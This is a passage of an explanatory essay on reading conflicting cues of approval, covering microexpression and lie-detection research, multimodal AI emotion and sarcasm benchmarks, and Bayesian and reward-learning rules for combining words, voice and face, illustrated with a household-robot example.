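Ekman and Friesen thought that most observers overlook microexpressions but that expert clinicians can read them at normal speed. Software that checks every frame of an ordinary webcam video would have only about one frame in which to detect an expression lasting 1/25 of a second, the traditional figure for a microexpression.

Matsumoto and Wilson point out that *Cues to deception* can't settle whether microexpressions reveal lies, because no peer-reviewed study had tested this when the paper appeared. Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and their colleagues ran the first tests. They showed people emotional images and told them to display either what they felt or something false. This is closer to masking than most lie experiments are, because people had to hide a feeling rather than a fact. In the 2008 study, microexpressions made up only 2% of all expressions. Matsumoto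 and Wilson quote critics who say that later tests of this kind failed to distinguish honest people from deceitful ones.

Matsumoto and Wilson reply that 1/25 of a second was the wrong cutoff. In a 2018 study, Matsumoto and Hwang interviewed people at a mock checkpoint, some of whom had to lie about a malicious plan. They counted expressions lasting up to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. Expressions within the 0.2-second cutoff were very rare, but the counts at the three longer cutoffs distinguished liars from truth tellers. Liars also showed more of these expressions when they lied than when they answered questions that gave them no reason to lie. Truth tellers showed no such increase, so the questions themselves were probably not the cause.

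Comparing each person with themselves is a strength of the study, but its longer cutoffs change the original claim. Ekman and Friesen wrote in 1969 that ordinary expressions, which anyone can see, often last about half a second. The result is therefore evidence that fairly brief negative expressions can accompany serious lies, and weaker evidence for expressions too fast to notice.

Microexpressions would be of limited use even if they were perfectly reliable, because they are rare. If one appeared in 2% of masked reactions and never in sincere ones, a robot that saw it would know that its owner was displeased. But the robot would see none in the other 98% of masked reactions, and it could infer almost nothing from their absence.

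### Software that detects lies

Automated systems could find patterns that human coders never thought to measure. Hartwig and Bond left machine learning out of their 2014 analysis, so their 68% isn't an upper limit for software. The studies that Matsumoto and Wilson cite in favour of combined cues include several that extract behaviour from video automatically, and one that uses recordings of real trials.

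The measured accuracy of such a system depends heavily on which data its developers hold back for testing. Hartwig and Bond describe an unusually large collection of 8,406 utterances, with 255 measured features of speech, from just 32 speakers. If developers split a collection like this at random, the same voices will appear in both the training and the test data. The software could then learn that one hoarse speaker lied a lot, and score well without learning anything about lying. The effective sample size for testing whether the software works on strangers is much closer to 32 than to 8,406.

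Keeping each speaker entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data prevents a system from scoring well by recognizing speakers, but it doesn't show that the system works in new settings. If the liars in an experiment all invented an alibi and the truth tellers all described their morning, a system could learn to tell the tasks apart instead of detecting lies. The classifier that separated frustrated smiles from delighted ones could also have learned differences between tasks. A convincing test would train the system on settings such as alibis and job interviews, then test it on new people giving opinions about a gift.

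It is also hard to establish who lied in recordings from real life. If developers take a court's verdict as proof, some of the labels may depend on how honest the defendant looked to the jury. Software trained on those labels would partly learn to imitate jurors.

Accuracy on strangers matters less for a robot that lives only with its owner. Its developers can let it learn the peculiarities of the owner's voice, as long as they test it on new occasions. It also needs a record of which of the owner's kind words were sincere, and the owner is unlikely to supply one.

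### How far polite approval resembles a lie

Bond and DePaulo excluded judgements of people's feelings, including feelings that people were trying to conceal. Their 54% figure therefore does not cover masked displeasure, which could in principle be easier to detect. Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis suggests that the difference is small. The average correlation was 0.56 for lies about feelings, attitudes and opinions and 0.52 for lies about facts. The difference was not significant, but only 23 of the 144 groups had lied about feelings.

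Polite approval should be harder to detect than the lies in these experiments. Little is at stake, so the speaker has no strong fear or guilt to reveal. Bond and DePaulo describe everyday lies as told on the spur of the moment and without remorse, and note that some follow a script that takes less effort than careful honesty. Polite approval is also well practiced, since most adults have said "that's great, thanks" thousands of times. In experiments that varied preparation time, planned lies were somewhat harder to detect than unplanned ones.

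A thank-you is also very short. Someone who invents an alibi has to supply details, which can be thin or implausible. That helps explain why so many of the cues in Hartwig and Bond's studies concerned what people said. "That's great, thanks" contains no story to check, so the agent has only the voice and face to judge by, and these are the weaker part of the evidence.

The agent has one advantage over the judges in these experiments, who nearly always assessed strangers. It sees the same person repeatedly, so it can learn their baseline, meaning how they normally look and sound. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges who had already seen a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Across all the studies, judges with a baseline also believed speakers slightly more often, so familiarity seems to make people more trusting.

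A gain of less than four percentage points is disappointing, but those judges had known the speaker only briefly and usually had no way to learn from their mistakes. A household robot could keep a record for months and compare each reaction with what the owner did next. Suppose the owner says "I like it" about 100 changes and later reverses 20 of them. If the owner's voice was flat for 10 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80, a flat voice is five times as common with changes the owner reverses, a likelihood ratio of 5. Hearing one would raise the chance that the owner dislikes a change from 20% to 56%, a much larger increase than the average judge's suspicion would justify.

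Even after 100 changes, that estimate is based on the 18 occasions when the voice was flat, and its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 78%. The robot would also need to keep updating the estimate, since people may become less expressive as they get used to a machine.

The more serious problem is that the record captures displeasure only when the owner acts on it. If the owner dislikes a new layout, says thank you and then puts up with it for years, the robot will count that reaction among the 80 satisfied ones. If an owner always did this, the robot would collect many recordings of their polite voice and label them all as approval.

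## How AI models read people whose channels conflict

A household robot that arrived yesterday has no record of how its owner's voice relates to what the owner does next. Its developers could connect it to a multimodal model, a language model that accepts sound and video as well as text, and use that model to infer what the owner feels. The model is trained on a huge amount of human conversation, so it might recognise a flat "that's great, thanks" without training on this owner. When the channels conflict, though, its answer can depend on how the developers feed in each channel.

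### From a recording to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Separate networks called encoders convert sound and video into similar lists, which the model treats as additional tokens.

To produce each word of its answer, the model gives every earlier token an attention weight. Each of its many layers does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The weights in a head add up to 1, so more weight on one channel leaves less for the rest.

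Developers often give the channels very different numbers of tokens. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Emotion-LLaMA, a model built to recognise and explain emotions, uses 256 tokens for video and one for audio. If all these tokens had equal attention weights, the audio token's weight would be less than 0.005. In the model's middle layers, however, it was above 0.15, while no video token had a weight of more than about 0.001.

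### Sound against picture

To test how this affects the models' answers, Han and colleagues built CA-MER, a benchmark of 1,500 film and television clips. In 500 clips only the video matches the character's true emotion, in 500 only the sound does, and in 500 both do. In one example, a man's wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. He speaks calmly, but his face shows grief.

Emotion-LLaMA was 60% accurate when only the sound matched the true emotion and 48% accurate when only the video did. VITA-1.5, a general-purpose model, had a similar gap, 58% against 49%. Han and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on sound, but some of the gap could arise because models read faces badly. Chat-UniVi, which receives no sound, scored 43% when the video matched the true emotion and 42% when the video was misleading, although it should have done best when the video matched.

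The researchers then tested whether the number of tokens causes the bias by training versions of Emotion-LLaMA with more and more copies of the audio token, up to 256. The extra copies reduced the influence of sound. Accuracy rose on clips with the right emotion in the video and fell on clips with the right emotion in the sound. With 256 tokens for each channel, the model did better on the video clips.

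The copied tokens contained no new information, so the number of tokens affects which channel this model relies on. Han and colleagues think that video spreads its information thinly over many noisy tokens, so models come to favour the compact audio token. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the number of tokens, so it can't confirm that noise plays a part.

Their remedy, MoSEAR, has two parts. The first is a set of small trainable modules that handle visual and other tokens separately, with a gate that keeps the weight of each group between 0.4 and 0.6. The second adjusts attention while the model answers. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to sound and 0.2 to video, a ratio of 3, while the ratio for its whole layer is 1.5. MoSEAR moves 0.12 from sound to video, so the head gives 0.48 to sound and 0.32 to video, a ratio of 1.5. It does this only in layers where sound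 gets more attention than video.

With both parts, accuracy rose from 48% to 58% on the video clips, from 60% to 65% on the sound clips and from 59% to 68% on the clips without a conflict. This narrowed the gap between video and sound clips from 12 points to 7. People also rated the explanations out of 10, without knowing which model wrote them. Their ratings rose by about 0.8 on the sound clips and the clips without a conflict, but by only 0.35 on the video clips, where the main problem was.

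In *AV-EMO-REASONING*, Zhou, Patel and colleagues (2025) spliced recordings, much as DePaulo did in 1978, and found the same preference for sound. They took two clips of the same speaker expressing opposite emotions and combined the sound from one with the video from the other. Three models named the emotion in the sound 64% to 76% of the time, the emotion in the video 2% to 11% of the time, and neither the rest of the time.

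Zhou and colleagues add that sound was not the more reliable channel, but their figures don't show that the models, which clearly favoured sound, would have done better by favouring the face. On ordinary clips from the same collection, the models were right 76% to 79% of the time from video with the speech replaced by noise, and 55% to 72% from sound with a frozen picture. These accuracies may mostly reflect guessing. With both channels intact, the models were 72% to 77% accurate, but their macro-F1, a score that counts rare emotions as heavily as common ones, was only 0.29 to 0.36. If one of the four emotions made up 77% of the clips, a model that always named it would be 77% accurate with a macro-F1 of 0.22.

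### Transcript against voice

Other experiments have found a bias towards text. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models a recording and a transcript that differed in one detail, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". Billa told the models that the transcript might be wrong and that they should answer from what they heard. Across 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the transcript 17% of the time, GPT-4o 23%, Ultravox 49% and Qwen2-Audio 63%.

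How well the models process audio can't fully explain this. Gemini was 97% accurate when it had only the recording. When Billa replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, leaving the models to choose between two texts, Gemini followed the wrong one only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. The models followed the instruction much better when choosing between two texts than between a text and a recording.

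The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the false transcript 19% of the time under the standard warning and 4% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Asking it to write down what it heard before answering, which a developer might well do to make a voice assistant more careful, raised the figure to 33%.

Billa's conflicts concern facts, so they don't show how models treat tone. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested tone with neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", that actors had spoken with different emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni identified the emotion 34% of the time from the recording alone. When it also received a transcript, which only repeated the words in the recording, its accuracy dropped to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 35% to 42%,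 so a transcript doesn't always make a model neglect the voice.

Wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs were even harder to interpret. The five models that could process them were right 16% to 23% of the time. Always naming the most common emotion would have been right 33% of the time, so an agent that relied on one of these models would learn little from such sounds.

### How both biases can be true

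The two sets of experiments compare different pairs of channels. In CA-MER and the spliced clips, sound conflicts with the picture, and the sound includes the speaker's words as well as their tone. In the experiments by Billa and by Chen, Guo and colleagues, sound conflicts with written text. A model that relied most on written words, then on sound and least on the picture would show an "audio bias" in the first set and a "text bias" in the second. That ranking is the reverse of Mehrabian's, in which the face counts most and words least.

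That ranking is only a tendency and depends partly on the set-up. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) warns that an apparent preference for text can reflect where the text appears in the prompt. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) tested models with the text before and after the sound, and found that text dominated either way.

If the robot transcribes the owner's thanks before passing the speech on, the model receives the kind words twice, as text and in the recording, but the flat tone only once. The smile is part of a few hundred video tokens. A model with the biases above would probably report approval.

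A channel can also influence a model's answers considerably without making them much more accurate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni lines from the television series *Friends* and asked for the speaker's emotion. The model was 61.9% accurate from text alone and 62.8% accurate with the matching sound and video. When the researchers used sound and video from an unrelated conversation instead, 19% of its answers changed and accuracy fell to 58.2%, lower than with text alone. A developer who measured only the gain from adding sound and video would conclude that they hardly mattered.

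### Whether conflict itself causes mistakes

Jing and Laban measured how far words and voice diverge naturally, rather than in the extreme conflicts that splicing and false transcripts create. Their method scores each on three scales from −1 to 1: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). It averages ratings from a dictionary to score the words and uses a trained network to estimate the scores for the voice.

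Suppose the owner's words are at (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) and the flat voice is at (−0.1, −0.3, −0.1). The differences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16), or about 0.98. Jing and Laban fit two overlapping bell curves to the distances in a collection of utterances, one for small distances and one for large. The incongruence score is the probability that an utterance belongs to the curve for large distances. On 180 utterances, the score correlated reasonably well (0.65) with two people's judgements of whether words and voice conflicted, though the two people agreed with each other only moderately.

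They then tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on three collections. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of an error as follows.

| Collection | Kind of speech | Text only | Text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | Scripted emotional sentences | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD | Dialogue from *Friends* | 1.11 (not significant) | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Opinions in online videos | 1.22 | 1.20 |

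These effects are modest. With a simple prompt, the model was wrong 42% of the time on MELD, and an increase of one standard deviation would raise that to about 45%.

Jing and Laban interpret the right-hand column as evidence that models make more errors when they combine channels that disagree. The scripted sentences support this, since a larger gap led to more errors only when the model could hear the speaker. In the online videos, however, the score predicted errors equally well when the model had only the text. The model then had no voice to conflict with the words, so something else about those utterances must have made them difficult. The effect in the videos also disappeared when the researchers counted unusable answers as errors, and neither of the other two models showed a significant effect on MELD or CMU-MOSEI.

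Jing and Laban also trained three simple classifiers on the scripted sentences, using only the six numbers that describe the words and the voice. The classifiers were 85% to 96% accurate overall and, unlike the language models, did better on utterances with large gaps. This makes sense if some emotions typically produce particular mismatches. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which emotion a given mismatch indicates, whereas the language models had only a prompt.

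The result would be encouraging for a robot that learns from its own owner, but the scripted sentences make the task too easy. Speakers in that collection read from a fixed list, and each sentence was written for one emotion. A classifier could therefore recognise a sentence from its three text numbers and match it to that emotion, without learning anything about mismatches. People don't speak from a fixed list when they talk about their kitchens, so this shortcut wouldn't work there.

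### Recognising sarcasm

Sarcasm is the kind of conflict between channels that AI models have been trained on most. In 2019, Castro, Hazarika and colleagues released MUStARD, a set of 690 sitcom clips with video, sound, transcripts and the preceding dialogue. Half of the clips are sarcastic. A later version, MUStARD++, has 1,202 clips.

In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) tested six open models on 650 of the original clips. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere clips. Random guessing would score about 0.50, and always giving the same answer would score 0.33.

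| Model | Transcript | Still frames and sound | All three | Model's own description of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Only two of the six models did better with all the inputs than with the better of the first two, and each gained just 0.03. Qwen3-Omni got worse when it received the transcript as well. But the channels did contain complementary information. Pipal and colleagues calculated that, across their whole study, which also covered news and hate speech, always choosing the better of the text answer and the video answer would typically add 0.07.

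Of these four inputs, the model's own description was the best, or within 0.01 of the best, for four of the six models. This fits the wider preference for text, but the description failed badly for Gemma 4 12B.

*MuSaG* (2025) found a similar pattern in German, with a best F1 score of 83 from transcripts, 67 from sound and 61 from video. Written sarcasm is evidently easier for these models than it was for the students in Kruger's email experiment, possibly because people writing for broadcast put more of the joke into the words.

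Adding the voice can make a model detect sarcasm where there is none. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested sarcasm detection from transcripts alone and from transcripts plus sound, using MUStARD++ and Chinese stand-up comedy. In English, adding sound increased Qwen3-Omni's correct detections by 7.5% of all clips, but increased its false alarms by 9.8% of all clips. Half the clips were sarcastic, so the net increase in flags had a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, slightly favouring sincerity. In Chinese, sound added slightly more correct detections than false alarms. The abstract's claim that sound did not improve detection of real sarcasm is therefore too strong, but the false alarms are a serious problem.

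Chen, Wei and colleagues traced those false alarms to a stereotype of expressive speech. Sarcastic speakers in the English clips tended to have a lower pitch than sincere ones, but the sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcasm had a higher pitch and more pauses. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses by about half. The two Qwen models then called 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic. They made the same mistake on 19% to 41% of the Chinese clips, which were altered in a similar way. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made it less often, at 5% to 17%.

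This would make the robot interpret its owner's tone backwards. It might raise a false alarm when the owner says "oh... that's great!" in a high, delighted voice, but miss the sarcasm when the owner says it low and flat, as sarcastic English speakers often do.

These failure rates may not apply to the strongest current models. Pipal and colleagues used open models that fit on one graphics card, and companies have since released more capable successors to the commercial models in the other tests. Developers would need to run the pitch and transcript tests on the model they intend to use.

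### What counts as the right answer

A high score on any of these benchmarks shows agreement with its labels, and the labels rarely come from the person in the recording.

| Collection | Who is speaking | Source of the "true" answer |
|---|---|---|
| CA-MER | Film and television actors | Labels drafted by AI models and checked by three people |
| eNTERFACE'05 | People reading scripted lines | The emotion each line was written to express |
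| MELD | The cast of *Friends* | Observers who could see the dialogue |
| CMU-MOSEI | People giving opinions online | Observers' ratings of each emotion |
| MUStARD | Sitcom actors | Observers' judgements of sarcasm |

Observers often disagree with each other. Pipal and colleagues report that annotator agreement on the sarcasm dataset MUStARD was 0.23 in one round of labelling and 0.59 in another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that scored 0.95 against such labels would partly be reproducing the annotators' habits.

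A further limitation of CA-MER is that it leaves out clips whose combined meaning is absent from both channels, such as cheerful words and a blank face that together express contempt. GPT-4o drafted one label for the sound and one for the video, Emotion-LLaMA drafted a third for the whole clip, and people checked the labels. Han and colleagues then treated the emotion that two of the labels shared as the correct one, and discarded clips where all three differed. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can pick the right channel.

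Observers' labels work much better for sarcasm than for masking, because speakers want people to notice sarcasm. If someone hides their displeasure well, observers will label the clip as approval, and a model that detects the displeasure will be marked wrong.

A model that exactly copied Bond and DePaulo's average judge would score 100% on a benchmark made from that judge's verdicts. But if a fifth of owners' kind words were insincere, the model would judge their sincerity correctly only 58% of the time.

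Acting adds a problem beyond the usual differences between posed and natural expressions. The man in the CA-MER clip hides his grief from his wife, but the film has to let the audience see it, so the actor keeps his voice calm and shows the grief in his face. A model can learn to find feelings that actors have deliberately left visible. Someone who hides their dislike of a new kitchen isn't trying to let anyone see it, and their face may show no sign of it.

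## Ways to combine conflicting evidence into one estimate

A robot that has read its owner's words and face needs a rule for combining the two readings into one estimate of approval. The simplest rule is to multiply the prior odds that the owner approves by the likelihood ratio of each signal.

Suppose the robot that rearranged the kitchen starts with even odds that its owner approves (all the numbers in the kitchen examples are invented). The owner looks flat half as often after changes they like as after changes they dislike, so a flat face has a ratio of 0.5. The blunt owner from the earlier example rarely praises a change they dislike, so their praise has a ratio of 9. The odds become 1 × 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, an 82% chance of approval. The polite owner often praises changes they dislike, so their praise has a ratio of 1.5. The odds become 1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a 43% chance.

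The robot hears the same words and sees the same face in both cases. Whether it should expect approval depends on how often this owner praises things they dislike, so a general rule to trust words over faces, or faces over words, can't resolve the conflict.

### Multiplying the outputs of separate models

Software that reads words or faces usually outputs a probability of approval, which already includes the starting odds. Multiplying two such outputs therefore counts the starting odds twice. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, give the correct rule for an observer who knows what happened to somebody and can see their expression:

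P(emotion | event, face) ∝ P(emotion | event) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to 1.

Dividing by the starting odds can change whether a signal counts for or against approval. Suppose the owner likes 80% of the robot's changes, a language model puts the chance of approval at 90% from the words, and a face model puts it at 60%. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, or 93%. Dividing by the starting odds of 4 gives 3.4, or 77%. The face reading counts against approval because 60% is lower than the 80% the robot would have guessed without a camera.

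Ong and colleagues give the example of a friend who has just lost his job but is smiling. Their rule weights each cue by how well it predicts the emotion, favoring none in advance. In their experiments, participants saw the result of someone's gamble together with that person's face or a remark, and the rule accurately predicted what participants thought the gambler felt.

*Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) used more varied material: 604 pairs of an actor's expression and the scenario that prompted it. The scenario alone predicted people's judgements as well as the full rule did, and sometimes better, while the face alone was insufficient. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* also tests a rule missing from earlier comparisons, which gives the cues equal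 weight. It describes how people combine cues in still images as "simple but efficient". All three studies model how observers judge emotions, so even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the rule correctly identifies what somebody feels.

Goel and colleagues point out that the rule assumes an event changes a person's face only by changing their emotion. This fails when the owner smiles at a finished chore out of politeness, whether or not they like the result. The robot should therefore compare how often the owner smiles after a chore when they like the result and when they don't. Counting smiles at jokes or old friends would give it the wrong ratio.

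### When masking links the words to the smile

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the channels are independent once the robot knows whether the owner approves. Masking makes them dependent, because someone hiding their displeasure usually controls their words and face together.

Suppose owners who approve of a change praise it with probability 0.9 and smile with probability 0.8, independently. Half of the owners who disapprove hide it, praising with probability 0.95 and smiling with probability 0.9. The other half don't hide it, and do each with probability 0.1. Before any evidence, approval and disapproval are equally likely.

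A robot that treats the channels as independent needs only the averages for disapproving owners. They praise with probability (0.95 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.525 and smile with probability (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. If the owner praises and smiles, the odds of approval are:

(0.9 / 0.525) × (0.8 / 0.5) = 1.71 × 1.6 = 2.74, or 73%

A robot that models masking works out how often each kind of owner does both:

- Approving: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
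- Disapproving: (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.4325

The chance of approval is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.4325), or 62%.

If the owner praises the change without smiling, the independent calculation gives approval odds of 1.71 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 0.69, or a 41% chance. In the joint calculation, approving owners praise without smiling with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and disapproving owners do so with probability (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0925. The chance of approval is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.0925), or 66%.

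| What the owner does | Channels treated as independent | Masking modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Praises and smiles | 73% | 62% |
| Praises without smiling | 41% | 66% |
| Smiles without praising | 25% | 54% |
| Neither | 8% | 5% |

In this example, praise without a smile is slightly better evidence of approval than praise with one, because about 90% of the disapproving owners who praise are masking their disapproval, and maskers smile more than owners who are pleased. A person's words, voice and face can agree even when the person is insincere, because a masker tries to make them agree.

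The example depends on maskers smiling more often than people who really approve. If maskers smiled 60% of the time instead of 90%, praise with a smile would mean a 71% chance of approval and praise without one a 43% chance, much as intuition suggests. In ten Brinke and Weisbuch's videos, liars' behaviour matched their words almost as well as honest speakers' did, so a developer has little reason to assume either pattern, and the robot has to learn how its owner masks.

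A model can account for masking with few extra numbers. With ten yes-or-no signals, a table of how often each combination occurs among approving owners and among critics would need 2,046 probabilities. A model with one hidden variable for masking needs 31: ten for approving owners, ten for maskers, ten for open critics, and the share of critics who mask. Getting the data is harder, because somebody has to identify the maskers.

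### Weighting channels by reliability

Some software scores a signal on a scale instead of sorting it into categories. The usual way to combine such scores is reliability weighting, a weighted average in which each score's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its errors.

Suppose the robot scores approval from −10 to 10. The owner's words score 6, with a typical error of 2, and the voice scores −2, with a typical error of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so weighting each score by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.4. The combined score's typical error is 0.9, smaller than either channel's.

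People combine sight, sound and balance in roughly this way. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) report in their review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, that people perform close to the statistical optimum when their senses disagree slightly. Combining the senses even when they disagree a lot leads to systematic errors.

In the kitchen example, if both channels measured the same thing with the stated errors, a gap of 8 points would occur only about once in 3,000 times. But the formula gives a typical error of 0.9 no matter how large the gap is. The robot would therefore be very confident that the owner is lukewarm, when the owner may love the kitchen but be tired, or hate it but be polite.

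An observer can avoid this by first asking whether the signals have the same cause. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* describes an ideal observer who works out where a sight and a sound came from and, at the same time, whether they came from one place. The probability of a common cause follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a common cause after the signals = odds before × P(signals | common cause) / P(signals | separate causes)

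The observer then averages the two possible estimates, weighting each by the probability of its explanation. This fits how people hear a ventriloquist. When the voice comes from close to the dummy's mouth, listeners hear it coming from the mouth. As the distance grows, the mouth gradually has less influence on where they hear the voice, until they hear it in its true place.

Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the voice and words are both about the kitchen, so the odds are 4. If so large a gap is 20 times as likely when they have separate causes, the odds fall to 0.2, a probability of about 17%. The robot should then give most of the weight to the estimate from one channel alone. If the voice reflects a bad day at work, that channel is the words, and the averaged score is 0.17 × (−0.4) + 0.83 × 6, or about 4.9. If the words are only convention, it is the voice, and the score is about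 −1.7. In a perception experiment, both the sight and the sound have a location, so the observer can estimate each. But the robot is estimating only approval of the kitchen, and the size of the gap doesn't show which channel has stopped measuring it.

Liu and colleagues also argue that long-term learning should depend on the same judgement of whether two senses are responding to the same thing. People gradually recalibrate a sense that repeatedly disagrees with another, but this is justified only when both have the same cause. If an owner's voice always scores two points lower than their considered opinion of the robot's work, the robot should add two points to its voice scores. It should not change how it scores voices if the owner sounds flat only at six on weekdays, because something other than its work is probably the cause.

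In reward learning, reliability weighting has had mixed results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. They then combined the models' predictions, either with equal weights or with more weight on the less uncertain models. The combination matched the best single type of feedback in a simulated running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the average type, and sometimes worse.

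They suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. Polite feedback would make that problem worse, because they measured uncertainty by how much several versions of a model disagreed, and versions trained on thousands of polite thank-yous would disagree very little.

### Treating each signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues' model of behaviour as a pick from a set of options, which they call reward-rational choice, also provides a rule for combining any mixture of signals. Each signal has its own options, its own β and its own "grounding", the link from each option to something the robot could do. The probability of all the signals, given a reward function, is the product of one term for each:

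exp(β × reward of the chosen option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Jeon and colleagues ground switching a robot off as the robot staying where it was for the rest of the task. They ground punishment as the behaviour the person had expected, because studies show that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations. On that reading, an owner who expected exceptional work could give flat thanks for quite good work.

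When two options differ by one unit of reward, as in the earlier mug example, β is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The blunt owner's praise has a ratio of 9, so its β is 2.2, and the polite owner's praise has a ratio of 1.5, so its β is 0.4. If the polite owner says thanks and then moves the mugs back, a choice with a β of 3, the combined ratio is exp(0.4 − 3) = 0.07. This lowers the chance of approval from 50% to 7%. The thanks barely affect the result, which seems right.

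In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues examined what happens when the rationality parameter β is wrong. Engineers had often set β to 1 or used one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave simulated people known reward functions to pursue in small grid worlds, observed their feedback, and chose the β that best explained it. When the feedback was poor, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the default, and about as good as those made with the true β.

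Their most practical finding is that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. They prove that if a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person always chooses well, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. If the robot overrates thanks and gives them a β of 3, a single "thank you" raises its estimate of the chance of approval from 50% to 95%, and the robot is confidently wrong if the owner is only being polite. With a β of 0.4, the estimate rises to 60%, and the robot can still learn from what happens next.

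Politeness would make β hard to calibrate. Someone who plays a game with a known goal doesn't have to protect anyone's feelings, so their praise will track the goal closely. A robot that learned β from such a game would overestimate how informative praise is at home, which is more harmful than underestimating it.

A single β also can't describe a polite person accurately. With two opposite options, the formula implies that people praise what they dislike as often as they fail to praise what they like. The polite owner praises 60% of disliked changes but stays silent after only 10% of liked ones. If the owner likes half of the changes, the best-fitting β is about 0.6. The fitted model then gives praise a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of the true 1.5, and silence a ratio of 0.54 instead of 0.25. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improved inference even when people had systematic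 biases, and it would probably improve on the default here too, but it would lose much of the information in this owner's silences.

Adjusting β can't correct for sarcasm. β can't be negative, so praise grounded as a vote for the new layout can never count against it. The robot needs a different grounding for sarcastic praise, one that links it to the old layout.

Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of feedback type, which they call meta-choice, is itself evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct or instruct it, which suggests that stopping it was the more suitable response. In the kitchen, an owner who normally says "put that back" but today says "that's great, thanks" in a flat voice has chosen not to complain. That is some evidence that they can tolerate the layout, though it would be weak evidence from an owner who never complains.

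### What a second source of evidence can add

Extra evidence helps most when it distinguishes possibilities that the existing evidence can't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that many reward functions can fit the same data, even when the data is unlimited. Each source of evidence divides the possible reward functions into groups whose members it can't distinguish. The paper calls two sources incomparable if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't, and proves that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

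Suppose an owner may or may not care about clear counters, and may or may not care about having spices within reach, which gives four possible combinations. If their words reveal only whether they care about counters, and their face only whether they care about spices, each channel alone leaves two possibilities and both together leave one. The taxi experiment suggests a more realistic way to combine them. Faces in that experiment showed that something was bad but little about how bad it was, so a household robot could ask its owner to rank a few mishaps by severity and use the face to detect when one has happened.

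The theorem has limits. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same, and they suggest collecting evidence in several environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this approach, choosing both environments and feedback for what they reveal about the reward. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. If a robot misinterprets the signals from two channels, combining them can narrow the possibilities to the wrong reward.

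Recent experiments mostly support combining sources. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combined comparisons with ranked demonstrations, including examples of what not to do, and found that mixing types of feedback often helped. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Their method gives each type its own likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires, and fits one reward function to all of them together. In their model of stopping, for example, a supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate, with recent mistakes counting most.

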